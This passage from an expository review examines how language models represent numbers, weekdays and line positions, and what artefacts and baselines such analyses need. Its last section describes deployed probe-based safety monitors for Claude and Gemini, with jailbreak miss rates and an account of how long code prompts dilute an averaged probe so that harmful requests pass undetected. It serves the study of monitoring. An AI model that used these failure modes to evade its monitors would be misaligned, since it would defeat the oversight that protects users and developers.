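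Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons that Llama-3.1-8B uses for addition, about 0.2% of the neurons in the MLP of layer 18. Switching them off cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the layer's *other* neurons cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group writes to its own plane, where its neurons' outputs add up to a vector whose angle represents the sum modulo that period. Switching off the two neurons for period 2 made the model more likely to give neighbouring answers with the wrong parity.

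On sums with months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the neurons apply one set of weights to one of the two quantities and a second set to the other, then multiply the results. These products look like the ones in the formula for adding angles.

The same neurons add months, weekdays and hours, so the circles in this calculation are different from the circle of months. At the last token, where the model combines the two quantities, a circular probe finds no reliable circle of months before about layer 22, although the answer begins to emerge at layer 18. When Feucht and colleagues copied the result of "six months after August" into an ordinary addition prompt, Llama tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114, but never a month.

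Feucht and colleagues' result rules out addition by rotating the circle, at least in Llama. This is compatible with the experiments of Engels and colleagues, who changed Mistral's answers by moving activations within the circular plane, because a model can use a circle to identify the month it was given without rotating that circle to add.

The paper stresses that Llama's method of addition does not depend on the geometry of the particular concept. Goodfire's *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026) presents the same neurons as a mechanism that "operates over manifolds", which is also accurate because the number circles are manifolds too. A supporter of the manifold account can fairly claim the addition mechanism as a success, but anyone who had inferred the method from a plot of the months would have chosen the wrong manifold.

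### Counting characters to the end of a line

Gurnee and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts where lines end in text with a fixed line width, a task that comes up often in language model training. The model has to track how many characters are on the current line, infer the width from earlier lines, and determine whether the next word fits.

A linear probe after layer 1 recovers the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, even though the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve rather than a straight line. Capturing 95% of the curve's variation takes six dimensions. Removing those dimensions increased the model's error substantially only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the part of the activation in those dimensions with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line.

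The curve matters because of the way an attention head compares things. The head takes the inner product of a vector from the current token, which holds the count $i$, and a vector from an earlier line break, which holds the line width $k$. If each lies on a circle at an angle proportional to its value, and the head's weights turn one circle by a small offset $\varepsilon$, the inner product is

$$\cos\big(\omega\,(k - i - \varepsilon)\big) .$$

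The inner product is largest when the count is $\varepsilon$ characters short of the width, whatever the width is. If the count and the width each lay along a single line, the inner product would be a multiple of $ik$, which keeps growing with $i$ and has no peak near the end of the line.

The real curve has more dimensions than a circle, but the head turns it in this way. Before the turn, the count and width vectors have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Afterwards, each count vector lines up almost perfectly with the vector for a slightly larger width. Several heads use different offsets, and together they give a finer estimate of the distance left.

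The last step uses much flatter representations. Late in the network, the model represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, with only moderate curvature in each. A flat boundary is enough to determine which of the two is larger. A classifier based on such a boundary predicted real line breaks with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

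Gurnee and colleagues also used what they knew about the heads to cause errors in the model. In records of changes to computer code, the string "@@" marks a place where counting may restart. Inserting it into ordinary text drew the heads' attention away from the line break, and the model stopped predicting a new line where one was due. Most of the 180 other strings they tried had only a moderate effect. This is good evidence that they had found the right heads, but little evidence about curvature, since the string could also disrupt a head that compared straight lines.

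A later experiment suggests that models may not always depend on such a curve. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that removing a helix for character count at layer 5 had little effect on lines of normal width, but caused larger errors as lines grew wider. Either the model had another way to keep count on those normal lines, or the helix missed part of the representation.

### Comparing two numbers

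Curves matter much less in the number-comparison task that Hindupur and colleagues studied. They mapped the activations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using 1,000 random pairs of two-digit numbers, each in both orders. They then trained directions on 128 separate examples and tested interchange interventions on 400 more.

A successful swap changes which number the model treats as the larger. If the base prompt contains 12 and 61 and the source contains 99 and 61, the model should answer "12" after the swap. The table shows how often the model's answer began with the predicted digit.

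| Part of the activation replaced | First number changed | Second number changed |
|---|---|---|
| One direction at the first number, layer 13 | 94% | – |
| Whole activation at the first number, layer 13 | 7% | – |
| One direction at the second number, layer 13 | 0% | 79% |
| Two directions at the second number, one per number | 68% | 89% |
| The plane they span, layer 14 | 81% | 95% |
| Whole activation at the second number, after layer 14 | 83% | 99% |

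The first row quantifies the main finding, that one direction is enough despite the curve. The second row is a reason for caution, because swapping the whole activation, which includes that direction, should also transfer the number's size, but it almost never produced the predicted answer. Perhaps other information in the activation interferes. Training may also have found a direction that works through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use, a risk that Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge.

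The evidence that the network uses the plane is stronger, and in one respect swapping the plane works better than swapping the whole activation. When the experimenters changed the second number and counted only complete answers, swapping the plane still succeeded 94% of the time, while the success rate for swapping the whole activation fell to 12%. In one example, the second number was 33 in the base prompt and 70 in the source, and swapping the whole activation produced "30", with the 3 from 33 and the 0 from 70. Swapping the plane seems to transfer a number's size without its last digit.

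To find which neurons read the plane, the researchers ranked the 37,888 MLP neurons of layers 14 and 15 by their estimated effect on the answer. Twelve neurons, six in each layer, were among the top 20 both when the first number changed and when the second changed. These are the comparator neurons whose freezing weakened the swap. After layer 15 has combined layer 14's partial comparisons, the answer lies along one direction. Swapping that direction worked every time in the kind of case it was trained on, and 66% of the time when the other number changed.

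These interventions show that the directions are enough to change the answer, but the researchers don't claim that the model needs them. The test pairs were also easy, since the two numbers always began with different digits and differed by more than ten. Qwen gets all 8,010 ordered pairs of different two-digit numbers right, including close ones like 41 and 42. A direction that carries only rough size would do well in the experiment but be useless for such close pairs, so the model may need something else for them.

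### Is the right geometry relative to the task?

A network seems able to use different parts of one representation for different jobs, and Kantamneni and Tegmark's results support this. In GPT-J, the helix did better than nine principal components on addition, subtraction and telling whether a number is odd. It did worse on integer division, solving a simple equation and multiplying by 1.5, where it scored 5.16 against 6.65. The helix describes numbers well for addition, but it leaves out something the network uses for multiplication.

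*The Representational Geometry of Number* (2026) similarly reports that models place numbers in different subspaces for different tasks, though a linear map can often turn one arrangement into another. Even comparison may not have a single geometry. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) tested models on comparing quantities with units. Swapping the subspaces that represent the difference between the numbers and the difference between the units changed the models' decisions more than swapping those that represent each quantity's overall size. Qwen's method for bare numbers therefore might not apply to quantities in metres and kilometres.

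Context can also change the relevant order. *Context Is King* (2026) describes prompts that gave Gemma-31B a scrambled order for the days of the week. When the experimenters replaced one day's activation with another's, the model's answer followed the scrambled order. The model must have used the day's identity together with the new order, although the experiment doesn't show which directions represented either.

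But "relative to the task" is a risky phrase, because researchers can use it to excuse any result after the fact. It also doesn't quite fit the evidence. Llama adds months in base 10 and converts the total later, even though the task is cyclic and anyone reasoning from the task alone would have predicted a calculation on a circle of twelve. The relevant factor seems to be the operation the network performs, which researchers can't always guess from the task.

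The operation a network has to perform suggests which geometry to expect. An attention head that has to detect when two quantities nearly match can use angles, because the inner product then peaks near the match. An MLP that only has to tell which of two quantities is larger can work with one direction for each. Addition must be accurate to the last digit, which favours several circles over one line. Claude's line breaking fits the first two expectations, since it uses curves to judge the distance to the edge and a flat boundary to decide whether the word fits. This pattern comes from a handful of models and was easier to see after the results were known, so it needs testing on operations that nobody has traced yet.

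### One result, several readings

A supporter of the linear account will see the Qwen study as a clear success for it, because the model can apparently compare numbers without using the curve.

Position along a direction is not proportional to the number. Hindupur and colleagues write this position as $f(y)$ and summarise it with a logarithmic curve. The representation is still linear geometrically, because all the points lie on one line and only their spacing is uneven. If someone had named the plain number as the feature beforehand, a linear probe would have recovered it with some error, while the logarithm of the number would have passed the same test easily. As with the Othello labels, choosing the better-fitting version afterwards weakens the claim of linearity.

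For comparison the choice hardly matters. Any increasing scale keeps the numbers in order. In the shared plane, pairs of equal numbers lie at the points

$$\big(f_1(t),\ f_2(t)\big),$$

where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the scales for the first and second number. If the two scales have the same shape, these points form a straight line, and that line separates "first is larger" from "second is larger" however uneven the spacing is.

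The manifold account can plausibly explain this. Projecting the curve onto a single direction gives one coordinate, which is all that ordering requires. The model has only one representation of each number at this point and must also use it for other tasks, so it makes sense that the full shape is richer than any one task needs. In GPT-J, the helix has a straight component as well as circles, so comparison could use the line while addition uses the circles. It is unknown whether Qwen represents numbers this way. GPT-J reads a number such as 42 as one token, while Qwen splits it into digits.

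The region account fits the step in between. Qwen doesn't seem to apply a linear boundary in the plane directly, although one would be enough to make the comparison. Predicting what it does with 35 and 30 requires knowing which neurons respond in that part of the plane. Qwen may work piece by piece because, on a logarithmic scale, the gap between 10 and 11 is about nine times the gap between 98 and 99. A single comparison for the whole range would have to be very sensitive at the top, while neurons that cover smaller ranges could each have a suitable sensitivity.

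Nanda's objection to polytopes still applies, since any layer of neurons divides its input into regions. These regions are more interesting because they line up with the comparison, and because freezing a few of the neurons disrupts the comparison. Linear directions come before and after this step, so the region account explains the calculation better than it explains the storage.

The result gives little support to the onion account, even though position along a direction is a kind of magnitude. An onion representation would store both numbers along the same direction at different scales. In Qwen, the first number starts out along a direction that overlaps with the second number's, but an attention head then copies it to one that is almost perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.08.

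The linear and manifold readings predict different results in an experiment that Hindupur and colleagues did not run. An experimenter could keep the size directions, flatten the rest of the number curve, and test the same model on both comparison and addition. If the model can still compare numbers as close as 41 and 42 but can no longer add, the curve serves tasks other than comparison. If it also fails to compare close numbers, comparison needs more than one direction.

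## How easily a geometry can be fitted after the fact

Flattening the number curve would be a good experiment because it could show that either reading is wrong. Researchers often avoid that risk without meaning to. They can redefine a feature after a failure, as in the Othello case, or choose a projection, a map or a standard of comparison that makes almost any account look right.

### Why smooth data produce arches and waves

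Long before anyone plotted neural network representations of the days of the week, researchers in archaeology, ecology and psychology found that data with a natural order often bent into a misleading arch or horseshoe when reduced to two dimensions. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) explained why in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, using 669 votes by 401 members of the US House of Representatives. They applied multidimensional scaling, a relative of PCA that places points so that their distances match measured dissimilarities, and got two horseshoes, one for each party.

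In one model of voting, each politician has a position on a straight line from left to right. Each bill has a random cut-off on the line, with everyone on one side voting yes and everyone on the other voting no. Over 100 bills, a politician in the middle disagrees with one at either end on about 50, and the two at the ends disagree on all 100. If a yes is ½ and a no is −½, the squared distance between two voting records is the number of disagreements, so the three distances are about 7.1, 7.1 and 10, which are the sides of a right-angled triangle. The voting records therefore can't lie on a straight line, even though the politicians differ only in their left-right position.

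With many points, the bend takes the form of waves. Suppose that the similarity between positions $x$ and $y$ on a line from 0 to 1 depends only on the distance between them, say as $\tfrac12 e^{-|x-y|}$. Leaving aside centring, the principal components are then the functions $f$ for which

$$\int_0^1 \tfrac12 e^{-|x-y|} f(y)\,dy = \lambda f(x).$$

Differentiating the left side twice gives back the same integral minus $f(x)$, because the similarity has a sharp peak at $y=x$. So $\lambda f'' = \lambda f - f$, or

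$$f'' = -a^2 f, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{1+a^2}.$$

The solutions are sines and cosines, and the slowest waves have the largest eigenvalues. After centring, Diaconis and colleagues find that the two leading components are close to $\sin(3.67(x-\tfrac12))$ and $\cos(6.39(x-\tfrac12))$. Along the line, the sine essentially rises once while the cosine rises and then falls, so plotting one against the other gives a horseshoe.

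The order of politicians along the horseshoe is still informative, and it mostly agreed with the ratings of an advocacy group, Americans for Democratic Action. But the bend adds no information about politics beyond that order, because many other kinds of smoothly ordered data would bend in the same way.

Neuroscientists have the same problem with recordings over time. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, discuss a paper by Shinn on "phantom oscillations", in which PCA of smooth signals gives wave-like components although nothing in the data oscillates. Small differences in timing can also cause them. An appendix to *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* shows how, with neurons that all respond with the same single bump $z(t)$ but start at slightly different times. For a small shift $\tau$,

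$$z(t+\tau) \approx z(t) + \tau z'(t).$$

The slope $z'$ of a bump is positive and then negative, like one cycle of a wave, and PCA returns it as a separate component.

The choice of components to plot can also create a shape. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) re-examined some non-circular plots of networks that add numbers on a cycle. The points formed a circle whenever the two plotted components had the same frequency, and a looping figure called a Lissajous curve when the frequencies differed. The same activations can therefore produce either shape, and the paper's remedy is to show each component's frequencies next to the plot.

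A network can produce waves by the same mathematics that creates them in a plot, so not every wave is an artefact. Gurnee and colleagues give a toy example with points around a circle, where each point's vector is similar to its neighbours' and perpendicular to the rest. This arrangement fits easily in 150 dimensions. Keeping only the five leading dimensions adds ripples, so that similarity falls below zero with distance and then rises again. If the analyst discarded the other dimensions, the ripples are an artefact of the plot. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, however, the representations of character counts lie almost entirely within six dimensions, so the network seems to have done most of the compression itself. Reporting how much variation a plot leaves out helps to distinguish these cases.

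Frequencies can also help identify phantom oscillations. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) notes that in these oscillations, each component typically has its own frequency and slower waves explain more variance. In a network trained on data about atomic nuclei, the two leading components of the vectors for proton numbers separated even numbers from odd ones. Alternating between even and odd is the fastest wave possible on whole numbers, so it would come last if the pattern were due to smoothness. By the same reasoning, smoothness can't explain the circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10 that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in GPT-J, although it might explain the one with period 100.

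This test can't distinguish phantoms from real curves that come from the statistics of text. Karkada and colleagues found Lissajous curves in word embeddings, with the slowest waves in the top components, which is the same pattern phantoms show. Researchers would need to intervene on a network to find out whether it uses these curves.

### Nearly perpendicular by default

Findings of perpendicular features need a baseline as well, because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. To see why, turn the axes so that one of two random unit vectors lies along the first axis. The cosine of the angle between them is then the other vector's first coordinate. The squares of its $d$ coordinates add up to 1, so each is $1/d$ on average, and the typical size of the cosine is

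$$\frac{1}{\sqrt d}.$$

In the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B this is about 0.016, and roughly 95% of random pairs are within two degrees of a right angle.

A small cosine is therefore weak evidence that training has kept two features apart. In Qwen, Hindupur and colleagues found a cosine of −0.08 between the directions for the two numbers that the model compares. The model has 3,584 dimensions, so random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.017 in magnitude. The two number directions are further from perpendicular than most random pairs. Swapping each one had its own effect, which is better evidence that they are separate.

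Real activations don't spread evenly over all their dimensions, so $1/\sqrt d$ can be too strict a baseline. If nearly all the variation were in 25 dimensions, a typical cosine between random directions would be about 0.2. A safer comparison uses random directions with the same covariance as the activations, and includes some pairs of related features that should not be perpendicular. In 4,096 evenly used dimensions, by contrast, even a cosine of 0.1 is more than six times the typical random value.

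### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Interchange interventions test whether changing the activation changes the output, so they seem to avoid these problems. But they require a choice of alignment map to locate the variable, and *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* examines what happens when this map can be arbitrarily complex.

Its theorem relies mainly on two properties that real networks plausibly have. The first is that different inputs produce different activations, so a complicated enough map can recover the input from the activation and put the value of any chosen variable into any chosen coordinate. The second is that every output can be produced by some activation, so when the experimenter changes the coordinate, the inverse map can send the result to an activation that gives the answer the algorithm requires. In effect, the map runs the algorithm, and the network only has to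 keep the inputs distinct and turn the final activation into an output.

The theorem assumes the network can already do the task, but the experiments went beyond that case. The researchers used short stories in which one person gives something to another. If Kristi is the giver and Juana the other person, the model should finish the last sentence with "Juana". The hypothesised algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA.

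Of four Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, only the two larger ones learned this task. A non-linear map aligned the algorithm with all four, though less accurately with the smaller ones after full training. The alignment was perfect with randomly initialised models of every size. The largest model began to do the task at around step 3,000 of training, but an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every step, including before training.

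These scores came from test sentences that were not in the map's training data. When the test sentences also contained new names, the map failed. An ordinary held-out test can therefore be too easy, because it may contain new combinations of values from the training data. A test on values missing from that data is much harder to pass by memorising.

Even so, the flexible map did not fit every algorithm. In a small network trained on a logical task, it stayed at about 50% for an algorithm that copies the first input. The researchers suspect the map was too small, since the network does seem to encode this input. This means that a flexible map's failure is also hard to interpret.

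### A false variable from a linear map

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can also produce a spurious variable by combining two unrelated directions, so using only linear maps does not eliminate the problem.

Their thought experiment starts with a language model that matches verbs to subjects, with "is" after "the key" and "are" after "the keys". They add one neuron that records the subject's gender, $g=-1$ for "the man" and $g=+1$ for "the woman". No other part of the model uses this neuron, so the model behaves exactly as before. Suppose another direction $n$ controls the verb, with negative values giving "is" and positive values giving "are". "The man" and "the woman" are both singular, so $n=-1$ for both.

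Now describe the activation with new coordinates:

$$z_1 = g, \qquad z_2 = n - g .$$

This is an invertible linear map, and $z_1$ looks like an innocent gender variable. For "the man", $(g,n)=(-1,-1)$ and therefore $(z_1,z_2)=(-1,0)$. An experimenter replaces $z_1$ with its value for "the woman", which is 1, and leaves $z_2$ at 0. Converting back gives

$$g = z_1 = 1, \qquad n = z_2 + g = 1 .$$

The model now outputs "are". The reverse swap, from "the man" into "the woman", gives $n=-3$, and the model outputs "is". The model never uses $g$. The swaps change the verb because, in the new coordinates, changing $g$ also changes $n$. An experimenter who looked only at these swaps would wrongly conclude that gender controls whether the verb is plural.

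Sutter and colleagues prove that a linear map of this kind exists whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another controls the output, even if the two directions are perpendicular. Under stricter conditions, the map can be a rotation.

They then found such features in real models. In Pythia-1B, a learned map made the subject's gender change whether the verb was singular or plural. The map was only slightly more flexible than the usual rotation, with an extra linear step on two coordinates. This result shouldn't mislead anyone, since the model doesn't normally put plural verbs after "the woman".

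Their other example is more worrying because researchers might well expect to find the variable involved. When Llama-3.1-8B adds 27 and 64, the units add up to 11, so 1 carries to the tens. If the model has a variable for this carry, replacing its value with the one from 18 + 11, where nothing carries, should change the answer from 91 to 81. The MIB benchmark had proposed this variable, but rotations had failed to find it. The more flexible map succeeded at layer 20.

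Several results suggest that the success was spurious. Removing the two dimensions the map had found lowered the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs left it at 99.1%. The researchers could also make the same carry signal change answers by amounts other than ten, which no sensible method of addition would need. Inputs with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal of the plane, but the output changed when the researchers moved activations along the other. With ordinary subject–verb agreement, by contrast, singular and plural subjects already lay in the parts of the plane that produce singular and plural verbs.

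The right angle between the diagonals is the weakest part of this evidence. The map's extra linear step can change angles, and unrelated directions in Llama would be nearly perpendicular anyway. The removal test is stronger evidence, though Sutter and colleagues note that models can compensate for a missing part. They also have no exact definition of when two directions are "causally independent", so whether a feature is a parasite is partly a matter of judgement.

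The thought experiment suggests an easy check, which is to swap the whole activation as well as the small part. If swapping the part works and swapping the whole doesn't, the part is suspect. In the thought experiment, replacing the whole activation for "the man" with the one for "the woman" leaves the verb singular, because the real value of $n$ comes along with $g$. By this check, the direction that Hindupur and colleagues found at the first number is suspect, because swapping the whole activation there almost never worked. This doesn't prove that the direction is a parasite, since a whole activation brings other information with it. The plane they swapped one layer later looks much less suspect, because swapping the whole activation there worked about as well as swapping the plane. The check doesn't help with the carry, since the whole activation at that point would bring the source's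 entire answer with it.

### What random networks score

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to look significant by chance.

Looking for shapes in a language model carries the same risk. Five principal components give ten pairs to plot, so a model with 32 layers offers 320 plots. Seven random points have a 1 in 360 chance of falling in calendar order around a ring. If the plots were independent, the chance that at least one showed the right order would be

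$$1-\left(\tfrac{359}{360}\right)^{320} \approx 59\%.$$

Neighbouring layers are far from independent, so the real figure is lower. Luck can't explain a weekday ring that recurs across layers and models, but a ring found in a single plot after a search through hundreds is very weak evidence.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends running the whole analysis on random versions of the network as well. If the real network scores $T$ and $B$ random networks score $T_1,\dots,T_B$, then

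$$p = \frac{1 + (\text{number of } T_b \ge T)}{B+1}$$

is the probability value for the result. Twenty random networks are enough to get below 0.05.

Beating a randomly initialised network is much harder than beating chance. In one test, linear probes read from BERT, an older language model, whether film reviews were positive or negative. The probes beat chance at every layer, but they did not differ significantly from probes on 100 randomly initialised copies of BERT at any layer. A random network still preserves some information about which words a review contains, and words like "terrible" presumably reveal a lot about whether the review is positive or negative. For parts of speech, only probes on BERT's middle layers did significantly better than probes on the random copies.

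Another test concerns the linear account's evidence that models represent the location of places. Probes on Pythia-160M predicted latitude and longitude with an $R^2$ of about 0.45 from the token embeddings alone, and about 0.38 after the embeddings had passed through randomised layers. The trained layers did somewhat better, and by the end of the network the difference was clearly significant. The model therefore builds a better map than its embeddings contain, but much of a probe's raw score comes from structure already in the embeddings.

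The right baseline depends on the claim. *Dead Salmons* lists several that take little compute, including random layers with trained embeddings, partly trained networks, shuffled labels and random rotations of the activations. A rotation tests whether individual neurons matter, but it can't test whether a circle is real, because it preserves every distance and angle. Polytopes exist in any ReLU network, so the obvious control for them is an untrained network.

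### Testing a shape formally

A formal test requires researchers to say exactly what a geometric claim rules out. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) does this for the vectors that a language model assigns to its tokens. It picks a token and counts how many others lie within a distance $r$. On a $d$-dimensional manifold, the count should grow roughly as $r^d$, so

$$\log(\text{count}) \approx d\log r + \text{constant}.$$

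For instance, if doubling the distance gives eight times as many tokens, the dimension is 3. A significant change in the slope as $r$ grows is evidence against a manifold at that token.

The paper also tests a looser hypothesis, that the tokens form a fibre bundle, which is roughly a manifold with some extra spread around each point. The slope may then fall as $r$ increases, because the extra spread stops adding new tokens at larger distances, but it should never rise. In GPT-2, the token "#" passed both tests, with an estimated dimension of about 53. The token "φ" failed the manifold test but not the fibre bundle test.

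A pass means only that the test found no evidence against the hypothesis that the tokens near "#" form a manifold. A single failure is also weak evidence against it. At the paper's significance level of one in a thousand, testing GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens would give about 50 rejections by chance even if the hypothesis were true for every token.

The result also has less bearing on the manifold account than the title suggests. The researchers tested whether the whole set of tokens is one manifold. In the manifold account, the values of *each feature* lie on a manifold and activations add several features together, so the dimension should vary from place to place if some tokens involve two features and others five. The same kind of test would be more relevant if researchers applied it to one feature with many values, such as the day of the year.

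### How much flexibility to allow

Researchers who permit only linear maps will miss any variables that networks store non-linearly. They would not have tested the onion account of small recurrent networks, which explained those networks far better than linear subspaces did.

Philosophers have faced a version of this problem in deciding what counts as computation. Geiger and colleagues describe an early view that a physical system carries out a computation if some mapping links its states to the computation's states. "Triviality arguments" convinced many philosophers that this was too generous, because almost any system would then compute almost anything. Geiger and colleagues warn that loose rules about mappings can also make it too easy to claim that a system represents something. They think the best way to explore these questions is to look at generalisation and prediction.

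This seems a better standard than linearity. Linear maps can produce parasites, and the onion intervention had a simple form with a clear meaning even though it was non-linear. It also did much worse on small networks that stored the list linearly. But it succeeded on large networks that could not have been using an onion, so even an intervention with a simple form needs a control at every network size.

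The supporters of flexibility are therefore right that researchers need some non-linear maps, but those who use them should provide stronger evidence. The most direct way to account for a map's complexity is to train the same map on a random network and report the difference in scores. On the largest Pythia model, that difference is almost zero for the eight-layer map and a good deal larger for a linear map, whose score rose with the model's training.

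Choosing the simplest explanation won't always decide between rivals. *Dead Salmons* gives the example of a system in which $A$ and $B$ both copy the input and the output is "$A$ or $B$". Either copy is enough to explain the system's normal behaviour, and the two explanations are equally simple. Only an intervention shows that both copies affect the output. When the input is 0, setting either $A$ or $B$ to 1 changes the output.

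### A protocol, applied to the weekdays

These remedies fit together into a short protocol, which a researcher should complete as far as possible before looking at the main results:

1. Name a rival account and a result on which the two would differ.
2. Fix the feature, the model, the layer and the prompts.
3. Hold out some of the feature's values, as well as some of the prompts.
4. Run the same analysis on random networks and on smooth noise with no further structure.
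5. Charge for complexity by comparing each map with a simpler one and with its own score on a random network.
6. Predict the result of an intervention.

A good rival explanation for the weekday ring is that the days are seven separate features, which the network has packed into a ring because of how the words occur together. Both explanations predict the same plot, but they differ on whether points between the days mean anything. The feature is the day a token names. The researcher should choose the model and layer before plotting anything.

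Holding out values matters a great deal when there are only seven, as with the days of the week. After centring, the average activations for the seven days span at most six dimensions, and if they span all six, a linear map can send them to the corners of a heptagon in any order. Engels and colleagues gave their circular probe five components. If all five distinguished only between days, a probe could still reproduce five-sixths of the variation in a scrambled ring, on average over all orders. Testing on new prompts about the same seven days would not reveal this. A better test would fit the plane and the probe to six days, predict where the seventh falls, and repeat this for all 360 circular orders to see how many predict as well as calendar order.

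Smooth noise is a demanding control here. Suppose that the similarity between two days halves with each day of separation, counting the shorter way round the week. The first two principal components then form a perfect ring in calendar order and account for 61% of the variance. This ring requires no calculation with days, and nothing lies between its points. If the network treated the week as a line from Monday to Sunday, the two ends would be further apart. With the seven days evenly spaced on the horseshoe from the voting model, Monday and Sunday are more than two and a half times as far apart as any two neighbouring days. If Sunday lies as close to Monday as Tuesday does, the network has learned that the week is a cycle, but this doesn't show that it represents the week as a continuous curve.

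The ring does fairly well on complexity. Seven separate days can take up six dimensions, while the ring needs only two. In the early layers of Mistral, replacing only the part of the activation in the ring's plane worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation. A random network can't provide a baseline for this test because it can't do the arithmetic.

Before the experiment, a supporter of the curve should write down the prediction that moving along the arc from Monday to Thursday will make Tuesday and then Wednesday the most likely answer, with gradual changes in between. Wurgaft and colleagues saw this at layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B, but Gupta and colleagues saw the output change in steps at layer 2. If the layer can be chosen afterwards, supporters and critics can always cite whichever result fits their view.

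## Which geometry matters for monitoring and control

People who monitor or steer a deployed model have to choose a method and a layer before seeing the results, then rely on that choice for inputs that nobody has labelled. Monitoring only requires reading a property from activations the network has already produced, while steering requires creating activations that the rest of the network can use. The geometric theory that works best for one may therefore be a poor guide to the other.

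### Linear probes in deployed systems

Much of the case for linear probes is that they add very little computation, since the model has to compute its activations anyway. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a probe on every layer of the open model Gemma 3 27B would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many.

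Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic wanted to catch conversations in which a user gets a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They trained one linear probe on the activations of all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4 together. When they tested it on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to get past the model's safeguards, about 1.4% of the attacks still succeeded. That rate was nearly as low as with a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a full language model, though the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. The probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes, so a weighted average of their scores did better than either.

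In the safeguard system for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a linear probe checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second classifier. In a month-long trial, the probe passed on about 5.5% of real traffic, and the whole system flagged only 0.05% for refusal. False alarms are acceptable from a probe used this way, because they lead only to a second check.

This is a clear practical success, but weaker evidence than it seems that the model represents harmfulness as a single direction. Later layers are non-linear functions of earlier ones, so a weighted sum across all layers can detect properties that no linear boundary in any one layer could. Probes that used fewer layers did worse.

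In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) had more trouble with simple linear probes when trying to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes that Google DeepMind has deployed in Gemini. They trained most of their probes only on short prompts, then tested them on other kinds, including jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round safeguards) and prompts with around 900,000 tokens of computer code. The table shows some of the results.

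| Classifier | Attacks missed, long prompts | Attacks missed, known jailbreaks | False alarms, long prompts | False alarms, harmless security conversations | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 70.5% | 0.5% | 8.2% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.7% | 3.0% | 13.6% | 75.4% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 3.53% |
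| Attention probe, highest ten-token window | 3.0% | 2.4% | 1.2% | 11.5% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 6.1% | 8.7% | 0.7% | 19.7% | 2.04% |

The combined error includes several other tests and weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

The first row looks like a serious failure of linear probes, but most of the problem is the averaging. Suppose that each of the 100 tokens in a harmful request scores 4 and each token of harmless code scores −1. On its own, the request averages 4. Buried in 900,000 tokens of code, it averages

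$$\frac{100\times 4 - 900{,}000}{900{,}100} \approx -1,$$

which is the same as for harmless code. The second row uses a linear probe with the same training, but takes the highest value of a running average instead of the overall average. It catches nearly all the attacks, at the price of many false alarms.

The attention probes are non-linear because they first pass each activation through a small neural network. They also combine the tokens differently, so their lower combined error doesn't show how much a curved boundary helps. The plain attention probe is non-linear too, and it missed 88% of the attacks in long prompts. For this problem, the method of combining tokens seems to matter at least as much as the shape of the boundary. Kramár and colleagues got their best results by using Gemini 2.5 Flash on only the 8% of prompts where the probe's output was uncertain, although the error bars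 are wide.

### Does a direction stay valid?

Companies often retrain their models, which can move the direction that a probe reads. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes for harmful requests in four model families. The researchers trained each probe on a base model, then used it on a chat model and a reasoning model derived from that base. The direction for harmfulness rotated by up to 35 degrees, but the probes kept a similar AUC, which is the chance that a probe scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

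A simple model shows why a rotation can do so little damage. Suppose that harmful and harmless activations have normal distributions with the same spread in every direction, and that their centres are $d$ standard deviations apart. A probe at an angle $\theta$ to the best direction then has

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d\cos\theta}{\sqrt2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $d=3$, the AUC is 0.98 along the best direction and still 0.96 at 35 degrees.

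The score at which a probe should raise an alarm is less stable. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the AUC unchanged but can make a fixed threshold useless, and the researchers found that thresholds from one dataset did not carry over to another. On an independent set of prompts, the probes also flagged 29 to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful, so they were evidently responding partly to the wording.

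Detecting a harmful request is also different from predicting how the model will respond, since the model may recognise the request as harmful and refuse it. *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) makes this distinction and argues that detecting harmful inputs does not validate claims about a model's behaviour.

### Lies are harder to detect

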